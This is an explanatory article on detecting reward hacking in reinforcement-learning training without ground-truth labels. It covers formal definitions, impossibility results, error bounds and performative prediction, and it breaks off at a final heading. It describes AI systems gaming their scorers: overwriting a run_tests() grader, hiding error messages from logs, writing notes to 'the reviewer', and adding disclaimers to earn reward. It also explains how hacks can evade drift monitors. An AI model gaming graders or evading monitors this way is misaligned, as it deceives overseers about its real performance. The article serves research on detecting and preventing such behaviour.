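# Detecting reward hacking during training without ground-truth labels

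## What is reward hacking, and what is missing when there is no oracle?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, while its real performance stalls or declines. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats the term as a synonym for "specification gaming." The problem predates today's language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

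Anyone who watched that game for a minute could see the fault. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to models that write software and answer medical questions, and nobody reads every attempt. Detection therefore has to rely on indirect signs, and judging those signs requires knowing how the training works.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and treats it as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability based on the preceding text. In each training cycle, the policy receives a batch of prompts, like programming exercises, and produces *rollouts*, which are complete attempts including any reasoning and any actions such as running a command. A *scorer* gives each rollout a number, the *proxy reward*. An update then changes the model's parameters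 to make rollouts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

The scorer can be a test suite, a rule-based checker, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a second network that learns to predict human preferences. The designers care about the *true reward*, which is how well the rollout does what they wanted, but the cycle doesn't use it.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to perform the update. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of rollouts. Each rollout's *advantage* is its proxy reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because GRPO compares rollouts only within their group, it needs no extra network to predict a prompt's expected reward. *Designing Effective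 Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts per prompt.

Most runs also hold the policy near its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, with π the current policy and π₀ the starting model, it is

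KL(π‖π₀) = average over rollouts y from π of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on rollouts that the starting model rarely produces. Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most earlier work on reward hacking relies on this penalty.

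If a trick appears in 0.1% of the starting model's rollouts and 90% of the trained policy's, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 5.9. At a β of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.06 points, which is very little if the trick raises the reward by three points. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* recommends using the chi-squared divergence instead, which depends on the ratio π/π₀ rather than its logarithm. For the same trick, it is about 809. Both divergences measure distance from the starting model, which also grows when the policy learns a legitimate new skill.

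### Defining reward hacking

The coding environment of Wong and colleagues has a flaw that a hurried engineer could easily leave in. The model receives medium and hard problems from Leetcode, a site of programming exercises. It earns 3.0 points if its program passes the tests and another 0.5 if the program compiles. A function named run_tests() grades the program, but the model can replace this function by defining one with the same name in its own code. A program that doesn't solve the problem can then earn the full 3.5 points.

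The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is harmless because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

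Harmless proxies are very rare. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. If two linear functions never rank two points in an open region in opposite orders, they rank all points identically, unless one of the functions is constant. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that, over the set of all policies, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly optimally on the proxy are considered.

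The theorem concerns what could happen under some path of training, and the paper states that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which a search for high proxy reward would be unlikely to find.

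For someone watching a particular run, a definition with a threshold is more useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses the true reward of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, as its threshold. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the 2022 one. However, it can miss a hack that spreads after the policy has improved. For example, a run's true success rate might climb from 30% to 60% by honest learning and then slide to 40% as a hack spreads. The run has lost two-thirds of its gain, but it doesn't count as hacking because the policy still beats its starting point. Wong and colleagues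 instead class a run as hacking once the rollouts that exploit the loophole outnumber the correct ones, or once correctness falls below half of the starting model's rate. The onset of hacking, the training step at which it becomes common, therefore depends on the choice of threshold.

### Why a rising score fits both stories

If 15 of 16 rollouts on one of the harder coding problems compile but fail, and one gets full marks, the group's average reward is 0.69 and its standard deviation is 0.73. The rollout with full marks has an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others about −0.26. These figures are the same whether that rollout solved the problem or replaced run_tests(), so the update reinforces it equally in both cases.

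The training curve also can't distinguish solving from hacking. Let c be the share of rollouts that solve the problem and h the share that hack. If every program compiles, the average proxy reward is 0.5 + 3(c + h), so a climb from 1.4 to 3.2 means only that c + h rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The curve would be the same whether c rose from 0.3 to 0.9 with no hacking or c dropped to 0.05 while h rose to 0.85.

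A proxy can track the true reward early in training and still fail later. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the two rewards first rose together, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Spot checks during the first phase would have given the engineers confidence in the proxy shortly before it became unreliable.

### Hacking in current training runs

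Laboratories report the problem in their own production training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to reward hack and that the company did not detect this until late in training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a later model, Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. During a freeze that began in April, the company flagged over 10% of its production training environments. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks as well as hackable ones, and it excludes any flawed environments the company's checks missed, so the share open to reward hacking could be lower or higher.

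In OpenAI's best-known recent case, its models from GPT-5.1 onward mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Citing OpenAI, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces this tendency to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and training then spread the tendency to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that it developed without the falling evaluation or spiking training metric that usually reveals a bug.

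A related tendency, *reward-seeking*, also grew during one OpenAI run. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which it can do without hacking anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run of the o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred its opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's, and it trended upward from early to late checkpoints. Reward-seeking adds to the ambiguity of scores because, as the researchers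 point out, an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching.

Reward hacking seems likely to persist as models improve. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model cards of recent frontier models still show hacking. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of the summer's cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Released agents do it too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs agents on 25 scenarios of ordinary tasks, records cheating in 8.0% of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

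### What "no oracle" covers

An *oracle* is a source that gives the true reward of any rollout on request. Researchers who build a test bed have one. For example, Wong and colleagues, who study how policies evade monitors, can run every program against the original tests. In production there may be no oracle, for reasons that vary from case to case.

Some tasks have no ground-truth labels because, as with a research plan or a piece of advice, there may be no agreed right answer. For other tasks, the label arrives too late to use in training. For example, a code change can pass review and then break something months later, after the training run has ended.

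More often, a person could label any single rollout but not all of them. Each of the coding runs just described produces 256 rollouts a step for 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. The model is very small, but carefully reading every rollout from one run, at ten minutes each, would still take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

Human labellers can also be wrong. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that tricked the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp; a person with only that camera's footage would have had no better view. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Automatic judges are not a safe substitute. Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor that works at the start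 of training may later fail to detect hacking if its verdicts feed into the reward. Their remedy, GRAFT, which *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) also presents, keeps those verdicts out of the reward. Wrong labels are worse than missing ones because the people who make these errors believe they have checked.

### How engineers monitor deployed models without labels

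Outside reinforcement learning, labels are often missing or late. A bank that uses a model to approve loans learns only after months or years which borrowers default. The standard set-up consists of a fixed classifier, a stream of new inputs without labels, and a *reference set* of older inputs with known correct labels. The aim is to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs.

Three kinds of method attempt this. Confidence methods average the probabilities the classifier assigns to its predictions to get an expected accuracy. Drift methods compare the new inputs with the reference set and raise an alarm when they differ. Disagreement methods run a second model on the same inputs and count how often the two models disagree.

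How well any of them works depends on what has changed. Take a classifier that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, and let x be an input and y its correct label.

- *Covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x) stays the same. The hospital starts to treat older patients, but a given image still has the same correct diagnosis.
- *Label shift*: the frequency of the labels p(y) changes, while p(x|y) stays the same. A winter outbreak makes pneumonia more common, but pneumonia looks as it always did.
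- *Concept shift*: p(y|x) itself changes. Doctors adopt a new criterion, and an image that used to count as healthy now counts as ill.

Covariate shift can hurt accuracy even though the correct answers stay the same. Højmark and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Such a classifier does well until the mix of hospitals changes. Concept shift is harder for a label-free method, because the inputs can look exactly as before.

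### Two ways to carry this over to training

Training has two models, the scorer and the policy. Either could take the classifier's place, and the choice changes what counts as an input and what counts as a shift.

| | Deployed classifier | (a) The scorer is the monitored model | (b) The policy is the monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An X-ray | A prompt with its rollout | A prompt |
| Output | A diagnosis | The proxy reward | A rollout, or its final answer |
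| Missing label | The correct diagnosis | The rollout's true reward | The correct answer |
| Reference set | Old X-rays with known diagnoses | Rollouts from before reinforcement learning, with trusted grades | Prompts with known answers, and the starting model's results on them |
| What changes during training | Nothing in the model; the patients may change | The rollouts, at every update | The model itself, at every update |
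| Nearest kind of shift | Any of the three | Covariate shift | None in the inputs; the model's chance of being right on a given prompt changes |
| What hacking amounts to | No counterpart | High scores for rollouts with low true reward | Wrong answers in a form that the scorer accepts |

Reading (a) fits better. The scorer usually stays fixed and the policy keeps producing new kinds of rollout, while what the designers want from a given rollout stays the same, which is the definition of covariate shift. However, if the record of a rollout leaves out something that matters, such as a file the agent altered outside the log, two identical records can have different true rewards, and the relation between record and reward can change, as in concept shift. Label shift describes hacking poorly under this reading because it would require bad rollouts to become more common while looking the way they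 always have, and a program that redefines its own grader doesn't resemble anything in the reference set.

Under reading (b), the prompts usually come from a fixed collection, so an alarm for input drift would not go off even during severe reward hacking. The monitored model changes during training, whereas it stays fixed in the deployed setting.

Drift methods belong to reading (a) because they compare current rollouts with reference rollouts. Confidence methods mostly use reading (b), taking the policy's probability for its own answer as an estimate of how often it is right. The same technique works under (a) with a reward model's certainty about its score. Disagreement methods can use either reading. Under (a), several scorers grade one rollout, and disagreement among them is a reason to suspect the proxy reward. Under (b), several policies answer one prompt, and if their answers differ,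 at least one is wrong, provided the prompt has a single correct answer.

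## Can true performance be known without labels at all?

True performance cannot, in general, be known without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the confidence estimator ATC, proved this for deployed classifiers. The proof assumes that the estimator has the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the reference data, p_s(x, y), and the exact distribution of the new inputs, p_t(x), which is more than any engineer has. Knowing these distributions exactly removes sampling error, but p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given a new input, is still unknown.

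A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would settle its value. According to their Proposition 1, accuracy on the new data is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with p_s(x, y) and p_t(x), leave a single possible p_t(y|x). If only one remains, we can use it to compute the error of any classifier. If two candidates remain and disagree on some inputs that actually occur, we can build a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first candidate makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes label 1 less likely. On every disputed input, this classifier is wrong more often under the first candidate. Its overall error rate therefore depends on which candidate is true, and since both fit the same observations, the data cannot settle its accuracy.

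No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Any method that works relies on some assumption about the shift, whether or not its inventors stated it.

### One set of observations, two error rates

The paper illustrates this with two bell curves. For example, let x be a single measurement from a chest X-ray. In the reference data, half the scans are healthy, with x normally distributed around −1, and half show pneumonia, with x normally distributed around +1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. In the new data, the distribution of x is a mixture of 10% of the first curve and 90% of the second.

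Label shift and covariate shift explain this equally well. Under label shift, an outbreak has left only 10% of patients healthy, but scans of healthy patients and scans of sick patients each look the same as before. Under covariate shift, the hospital now scans a different mix of people, but the probability of pneumonia at any given x hasn't changed. The explanations differ most visibly at x = 0, where the curves cross. Half of the reference scans there were healthy. Half of the new scans there are also healthy under covariate shift, but only 10% are under label shift.

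A classifier that calls every scan pneumonia is wrong on 10% of the new scans under label shift and on about 28% under covariate shift. The correct estimator weights each reference error by p_t(y)/p_s(y) under label shift and by p_t(x)/p_s(x) under covariate shift. Either estimator gives the wrong answer if the other assumption holds, and no number of unlabelled scans can show which assumption holds.

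The paper's conclusion that the two errors differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. Its derivation contains a sign mistake, and the two terms can cancel. For example, a classifier that splits the scans at x = 0 has an error of about 16% under both explanations. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

### The same problem in a training run

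Suppose a scorer passes 50% of rollouts before training and 90% after, and careful grading showed that the passes before training were genuine. In world A, all the passes after training are genuine too, so the true success rate is 90%. In world B, hacks account for 40 of the 90 percentage points, so the true rate is still 50%.

Let M be everything the monitor records. If M is the same in both worlds, so is anything computed from it. An estimator that outputs 90% is right in world A and 40 points too high in world B. One that outputs 70% is off by 20 points in both, and no estimator has a smaller worst-case error. Seeing M also gives an engineer no reason to favor one world over the other more than before. If she gave world B a 30% chance relative to world A before looking at M, she should still give it 30% afterwards.

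*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that M can contain the entire training record and still be identical across the worlds. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the scorer either accepts or rejects each response, and assumes that the scorer accepts every correct one. The record includes the prompts, responses and verdicts, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Two runs with the same starting model and the same random choices could differ only in which accepted responses are correct. Their first batches of responses would be identical. The scorer does not use correctness as an input, so its verdicts and the resulting update would also be identical. The same would then hold for every later batch until training ends.

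A monitor that sees only this record will therefore report hacking as often in the clean world as in the hacked one. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help to find them, because for any accepted response there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it with a probability of at least one half. No automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also suppressing correct responses.

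*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves an older theorem with the same structure. In its example, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Without assumptions about how rewards become corrupt, the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. For every hypothesis about the true reward, an opposite hypothesis swaps good and bad but produces the same observed rewards, so whatever the robot gains under one it loses under the other.

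These theorems leave room for detecting reward hacking with knowledge of the task. Moya and colleagues construct two possible worlds that contain exactly the same text and differ only in what counts as correct. If a program replaces run_tests(), we can exclude the world in which it solved the problem, because nobody would accept that standard. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their argument no longer applies when knowledge of the task excludes some of the possible worlds. Reading rollouts and using a language model as a judge can work because both bring in knowledge that the scorer lacks. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for a subtly wrong diagnosis or proof, where the reader may not know enough to exclude either world.

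In practice a monitor often records much less, perhaps the pass rate and the average length of the rollouts. Worlds A and B may then look the same only because the monitor discarded the text that distinguishes them, which better logging can fix.

A small experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that a model's score can be far higher than its true accuracy. The model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the scorer checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the scorer accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

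### Which kind of shift is reward hacking?

Reward hacking is a covariate shift as long as the record of a rollout shows everything that matters to true performance. But the usual guarantee under covariate shift also requires overlap, which Garg and colleagues define as every new input lying within the range of the reference inputs. A hack that the starting model never produced lies outside that range, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

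Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built data sets with this structure in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one, each example is a short Python program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In the 5,000 trusted examples, whenever all three measurements pass, the diamond is there. The 20,000 untrusted examples can also include actions such as leaving a rock as hard as a diamond or overwriting the function that prints the vault's contents. All three measurements pass in half of the untrusted examples, but the diamond is gone in a fifth of those.

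The rules "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements pass" fit the trusted examples equally well and give different answers only on examples without labels. The trusted examples therefore don't determine which rule a model should learn. The programs do contain enough information to learn the first rule, since a model trained on the true labels learns the task easily.

The distinction between covariate and concept shift is unclear in such cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that reference data determine the probability of a label only for inputs that the reference distribution can produce. For other inputs, any probability is compatible with the data, so the question of whether their labels "changed" has no definite answer. The data alone therefore don't establish that hacking is a covariate shift, which also depends on defining the true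 reward as a fixed function of the rollout.

The classification changes to concept shift when the scorer sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them to /dev/null, which discards them. Suppose that before training, 95% of the logs without an error message came from successful installations. Then the policy learns to hide its failures, and the figure drops to 60%. A clean log looks the same to the scorer as before, but it is now less likely to come from a successful installation.

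Overlap does not protect against this, because clean logs were common in the reference data. Reweighting would still give each clean log a 95% chance of success, and comparing individual logs would reveal nothing new. There may be more clean logs than before, but honest improvement would also produce more.

The missing information can also be the model's reason for a decision. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks whose true reward depends on both whether the decision was right and why the model made it, and a scorer that checks only outcomes can't detect the reason. More generally, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that a covariate shift can stop being one when part of the input is dropped. *When Shift Happens* (2025) adds that a change in one unobserved variable can cause covariate, label and concept shift at once.

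The same hack can be a concept shift or a covariate shift, depending on what the engineers log. If they also record the commands and the state of the file system, a hidden error becomes visible in the logs, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. Overlap may still fail, but someone reading the logs could find the error.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

The most natural starting assumption is overlap. Suppose the reference rollouts were 1% hacks, 50% genuine passes and 49% ordinary failures, and trusted graders marked the hacks as failures. After training, the shares are 40% hacks, 50% genuine passes and 10% ordinary failures. Reweighting multiplies the weight of the reference hacks by 40, the genuine passes by 1 and the ordinary failures by about 0.2. The estimated true success rate is 50%, which is correct, although the scorer passes 90% of the rollouts after training.

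No two long rollouts are identical, so overlap has to be judged by kind of rollout. Garg and colleagues extend their result to this case. It holds if some summary of the input contains everything relevant to the label and every value of that summary in the current data also occurred in the reference data. A summary that gives the same value to hacks and honest passes would fail the first condition.

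Reweighting also requires knowing the weights, which is easier in training than in deployment. A hospital has to estimate how its mix of patients has changed, but an engineer can compute each rollout's weight directly from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to it. But the weights grow quickly as the policy moves away from the starting model. If a trick rises from 0.1% of rollouts to 90%, its weight is 900, and a reference set of 1,000 rollouts contains about one example of it.

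Label shift would supply a different kind of weights, but assuming it during a training run amounts to assuming that hacking isn't happening. Suppose a scorer accepted 95% of correct reference rollouts and 5% of incorrect ones. If those two rates never change, a pass rate of 90% implies a true success rate of 94%. But if the true rate is 50% and the scorer still accepts 95% of correct rollouts, it must now be accepting 85% of incorrect ones. Hacking produces this kind of rise, which the label-shift assumption rules out.

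Another option is to limit how errors can arise. Everitt and colleagues assume that the observed reward is the true reward in certain states that the designers have made safe, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. In a training run, the safe states might be tasks with tests that the engineers have checked thoroughly and the policy can't tamper with. If 60% of prompts come from such tasks and the pass rate on them is 90%, the true success rate over all prompts is at least 54%.

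The limit on the number of corrupt states is less useful for monitoring because a policy can spend all its time in a single corrupt state, as the boat in the racing game nearly did. Monitoring requires a limit on the share of rollouts that exploit an error, and training tends to increase that share. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that the observed reward is never far from the true one, but rejected this assumption because all their examples violate it.

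The remaining option is to obtain a few trusted labels. In world B, 44% of the accepted rollouts are hacks. If a reviewer reads ten accepted rollouts chosen at random, the chance of seeing no hack is about 0.3%, so ten labels can distinguish two worlds that unlimited unlabelled data could not. Rarer hacks require more labels. If hacks make up 1% of accepted rollouts, the reviewer needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Precise estimates also require more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows for a related problem that the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

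The labels must also describe the current policy, which changes with every update. Reviewers introduce a further bias if they favour odd-looking rollouts when choosing what to label. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to combine a few labels with many predictions, notes that a correction is needed when the inputs in the labelled data differ from those in the unlabelled data. Auditors can correct for this by dividing each result by the probability of selecting that rollout, provided that every accepted rollout had some chance of selection.

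Labels can improve training as well as measure it. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues used audits to push the policy away from hacks found in the audits. The share of correct final answers rose from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. But auditing even a quarter can take a lot of time. In a coding run with 102,400 rollouts, of which the scorer accepts 90%, it would mean about 23,000 audits, or 3,840 hours at ten minutes each.

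### A bound in place of an estimate

A middle way is to give up on estimating the true error and ask how bad it could plausibly be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this with a second classifier, the *critic*. For a classifier h and a critic h′, the *disagreement discrepancy* is

Δ(h, h′) = (share of new inputs on which they disagree) − (share of reference inputs on which they disagree).

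If the critic were the true labelling rule y\*, disagreement would simply be error, and the error on new data would equal the error on reference data plus Δ(h, y\*). Nobody has y\*. Instead, one trains a critic to agree with h on the reference inputs while disagreeing as much as possible on the new ones. The assumption is that this deliberately hostile critic does at least as much damage as the truth: Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

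new error ≤ reference error + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)],

where Δ and the reference error come from samples of n_S reference inputs and n_T new ones. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points.

If the critic could be any function, it could disagree with h on every new input and the bound would be worthless, so Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to linear functions of either h's learned features or its outputs. They reason that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the reference data implies a low error on the new data, then the error probably is low. They acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, but it is useful because one can think about when it would fail.

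Across 11 image data sets, the feature-based bound held for every shift, but it differed from the true accuracy by 28 points on average. The output-based bound held in 98.9% of cases, with an average gap of 15 points. ATC's average gap was only 6.7 points, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. These figures exclude classifiers trained to represent the reference and new inputs similarly. For those classifiers, the output-based bound held in only 75% of cases.

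In training, h is the scorer's verdict and the new inputs are the current rollouts. In the run whose pass rate rose from 50% to 90%, suppose the 40 points of new passes look different from the old ones. The critic accepts the old kind and rejects the new, so Δ is 40 points. The scorer is then wrong on at most 43.4% of rollouts, and true success is at least about 47%. This lower bound is the same in worlds A and B, as the impossibility result requires. It is valid in both, but it is far below the true success rate in A and close to it in B. The bound can't reveal hacking, but it does show how much of the improvement still needs checking.

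*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing where reference and new inputs overlap. The paper also derives a more general bound with an extra term, λ, which is the combined error of the best single labelling rule for both sets of data. If the true reward is a fixed function of the record and the critic's class includes that function, λ is zero. If the policy hides its error messages, the same record means different things before and after training, so λ is positive, and nobody can calculate it without new labels.

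The assumption may not hold for a policy under optimisation. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it partly by arguing that nobody chooses the new data or the true labels to make the classifier fail. In training, the true labels still aren't chosen that way, but the data are affected by the policy's search for rollouts that the scorer accepts. The policy will find the scorer's mistakes wherever they are easier to reach than real solutions. That alone doesn't break the bound. If the hacks look unusual in the features available to the critic, it can reject them, and the bound widens as it should. But if they look like honest work in those features, the critic can't reject them without also rejecting honest reference rollouts, so the bound stays small despite the hacking.

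The danger is greatest when training rewards the policy for looking normal, for example by penalizing rollouts that a drift detector flags. A critic with discrepancy Δ yields a detector that tells reference rollouts from new ones with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training holds every such detector to 55% accuracy, Δ can't exceed 10 points, even if 40% of the rollouts are hacks. The bound did worst on images in a similar case, but here the policy changes the inputs while the features stay fixed. The bound is therefore more credible when the policy isn't rewarded for avoiding detection, though Rosenfeld and Garg didn't test it on data from a policy in training.

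## What changes when the policy produces its own data?

A policy's rollouts change because of the scores that earlier rollouts received, unlike a hospital's patients, who grow older whether or not the hospital uses a classifier. The scorer's mistakes therefore help determine which rollouts it scores next. The theory of *performative prediction* deals with this kind of feedback and explains part of what happens in training.

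### When predictions change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework replaces the usual fixed data distribution with a function D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

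PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on D(θ), the data this model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

A biased coin shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, which depends partly on the model's θ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a model fitted before any deployment has θ = 0.2. Deploying it raises the true coefficient on X to 0.22. Repeated refitting and deployment converges to the stable model, which has θ = μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.222. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. Its predictions are too extreme even after the coin has shifted in response to them, but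 they make the coin easier to predict by pushing it further from 50–50.

Retraining doesn't always settle. The convergence theorem needs three conditions:

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex*: as a function of θ, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ.
- The loss is *L-smooth*: its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ or in the example.
- The distribution is *ε-sensitive*: moving the parameters by a distance r moves D(θ) by at most εr. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

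Under these conditions, a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable point whenever

ε < γ/L.

If εL/γ is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance to the stable point by a factor of about 1,000. Perdomo and colleagues prove that dropping any one of the conditions can prevent convergence. In one of their examples, a prediction of at least ½ makes the outcome 0 and a lower prediction makes it 1, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

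Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the sensitivity ε is low enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with ε between γ/2L and γ/L where retraining is guaranteed to converge, yet it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### How far the analogy with training goes

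To apply this to reward hacking, let the scorer be the deployed model and let D be the rollouts of a policy trained against it. Retraining then means labelling those rollouts and fitting a new scorer to them. A scorer is stable if it remains the best fit to the rollouts of the policy trained against it. Stability is weak evidence that the policy behaves well, because the loss measures the scorer's prediction errors. For example, a scorer that correctly gives zero to every rollout of a useless policy has zero loss.

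The analogy fits less well in other ways. The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whereas a fixed scorer receives different rollouts at step 50 and step 350. Retraining also needs correct labels for the new data, and these aren't available without an oracle.

The best policy can also be very sensitive to small changes in the scorer. Suppose two tricks are equally common in the starting model, and the scorer gives them 3.50 and 3.49 points. With no KL penalty, the best policy uses the first trick every time. If the engineers lower that trick's score by 0.02, the best policy switches completely to the second, so no finite ε bounds the response. A KL penalty smooths the switch, because the best policy is then proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(reward/β), but the response can still be large. At a β of 0.01, the same correction cuts the first trick's share of the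 two from 73% to 27%.

The loss is also not strongly convex for neural networks, at least as a function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists regularised retraining as a way to avoid large jumps between rounds, but neither approach supplies the missing labels.

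The most important difference is that training searches for the scorer's errors. The closest counterpart in Perdomo and colleagues' work is *strategic classification*, in which loan applicants alter features such as their number of open credit lines to look more creditworthy, without becoming more likely to repay. In their simulation, the penalty for altering features grows with the size of the change, so each applicant moves a limited distance in the direction that the classifier rewards. The KL penalty limits a policy's movement in a similar way, but each policy update starts where the last one ended, and thousands of rollouts test the scorer at every stage. This search affects all the label-free signals, because a policy can become confident in answers that the scorer wrongly accepts, move away from its earlier rollouts through either real improvement or reward hacking, and settle on errors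 that several scorers share.

### The best of 100

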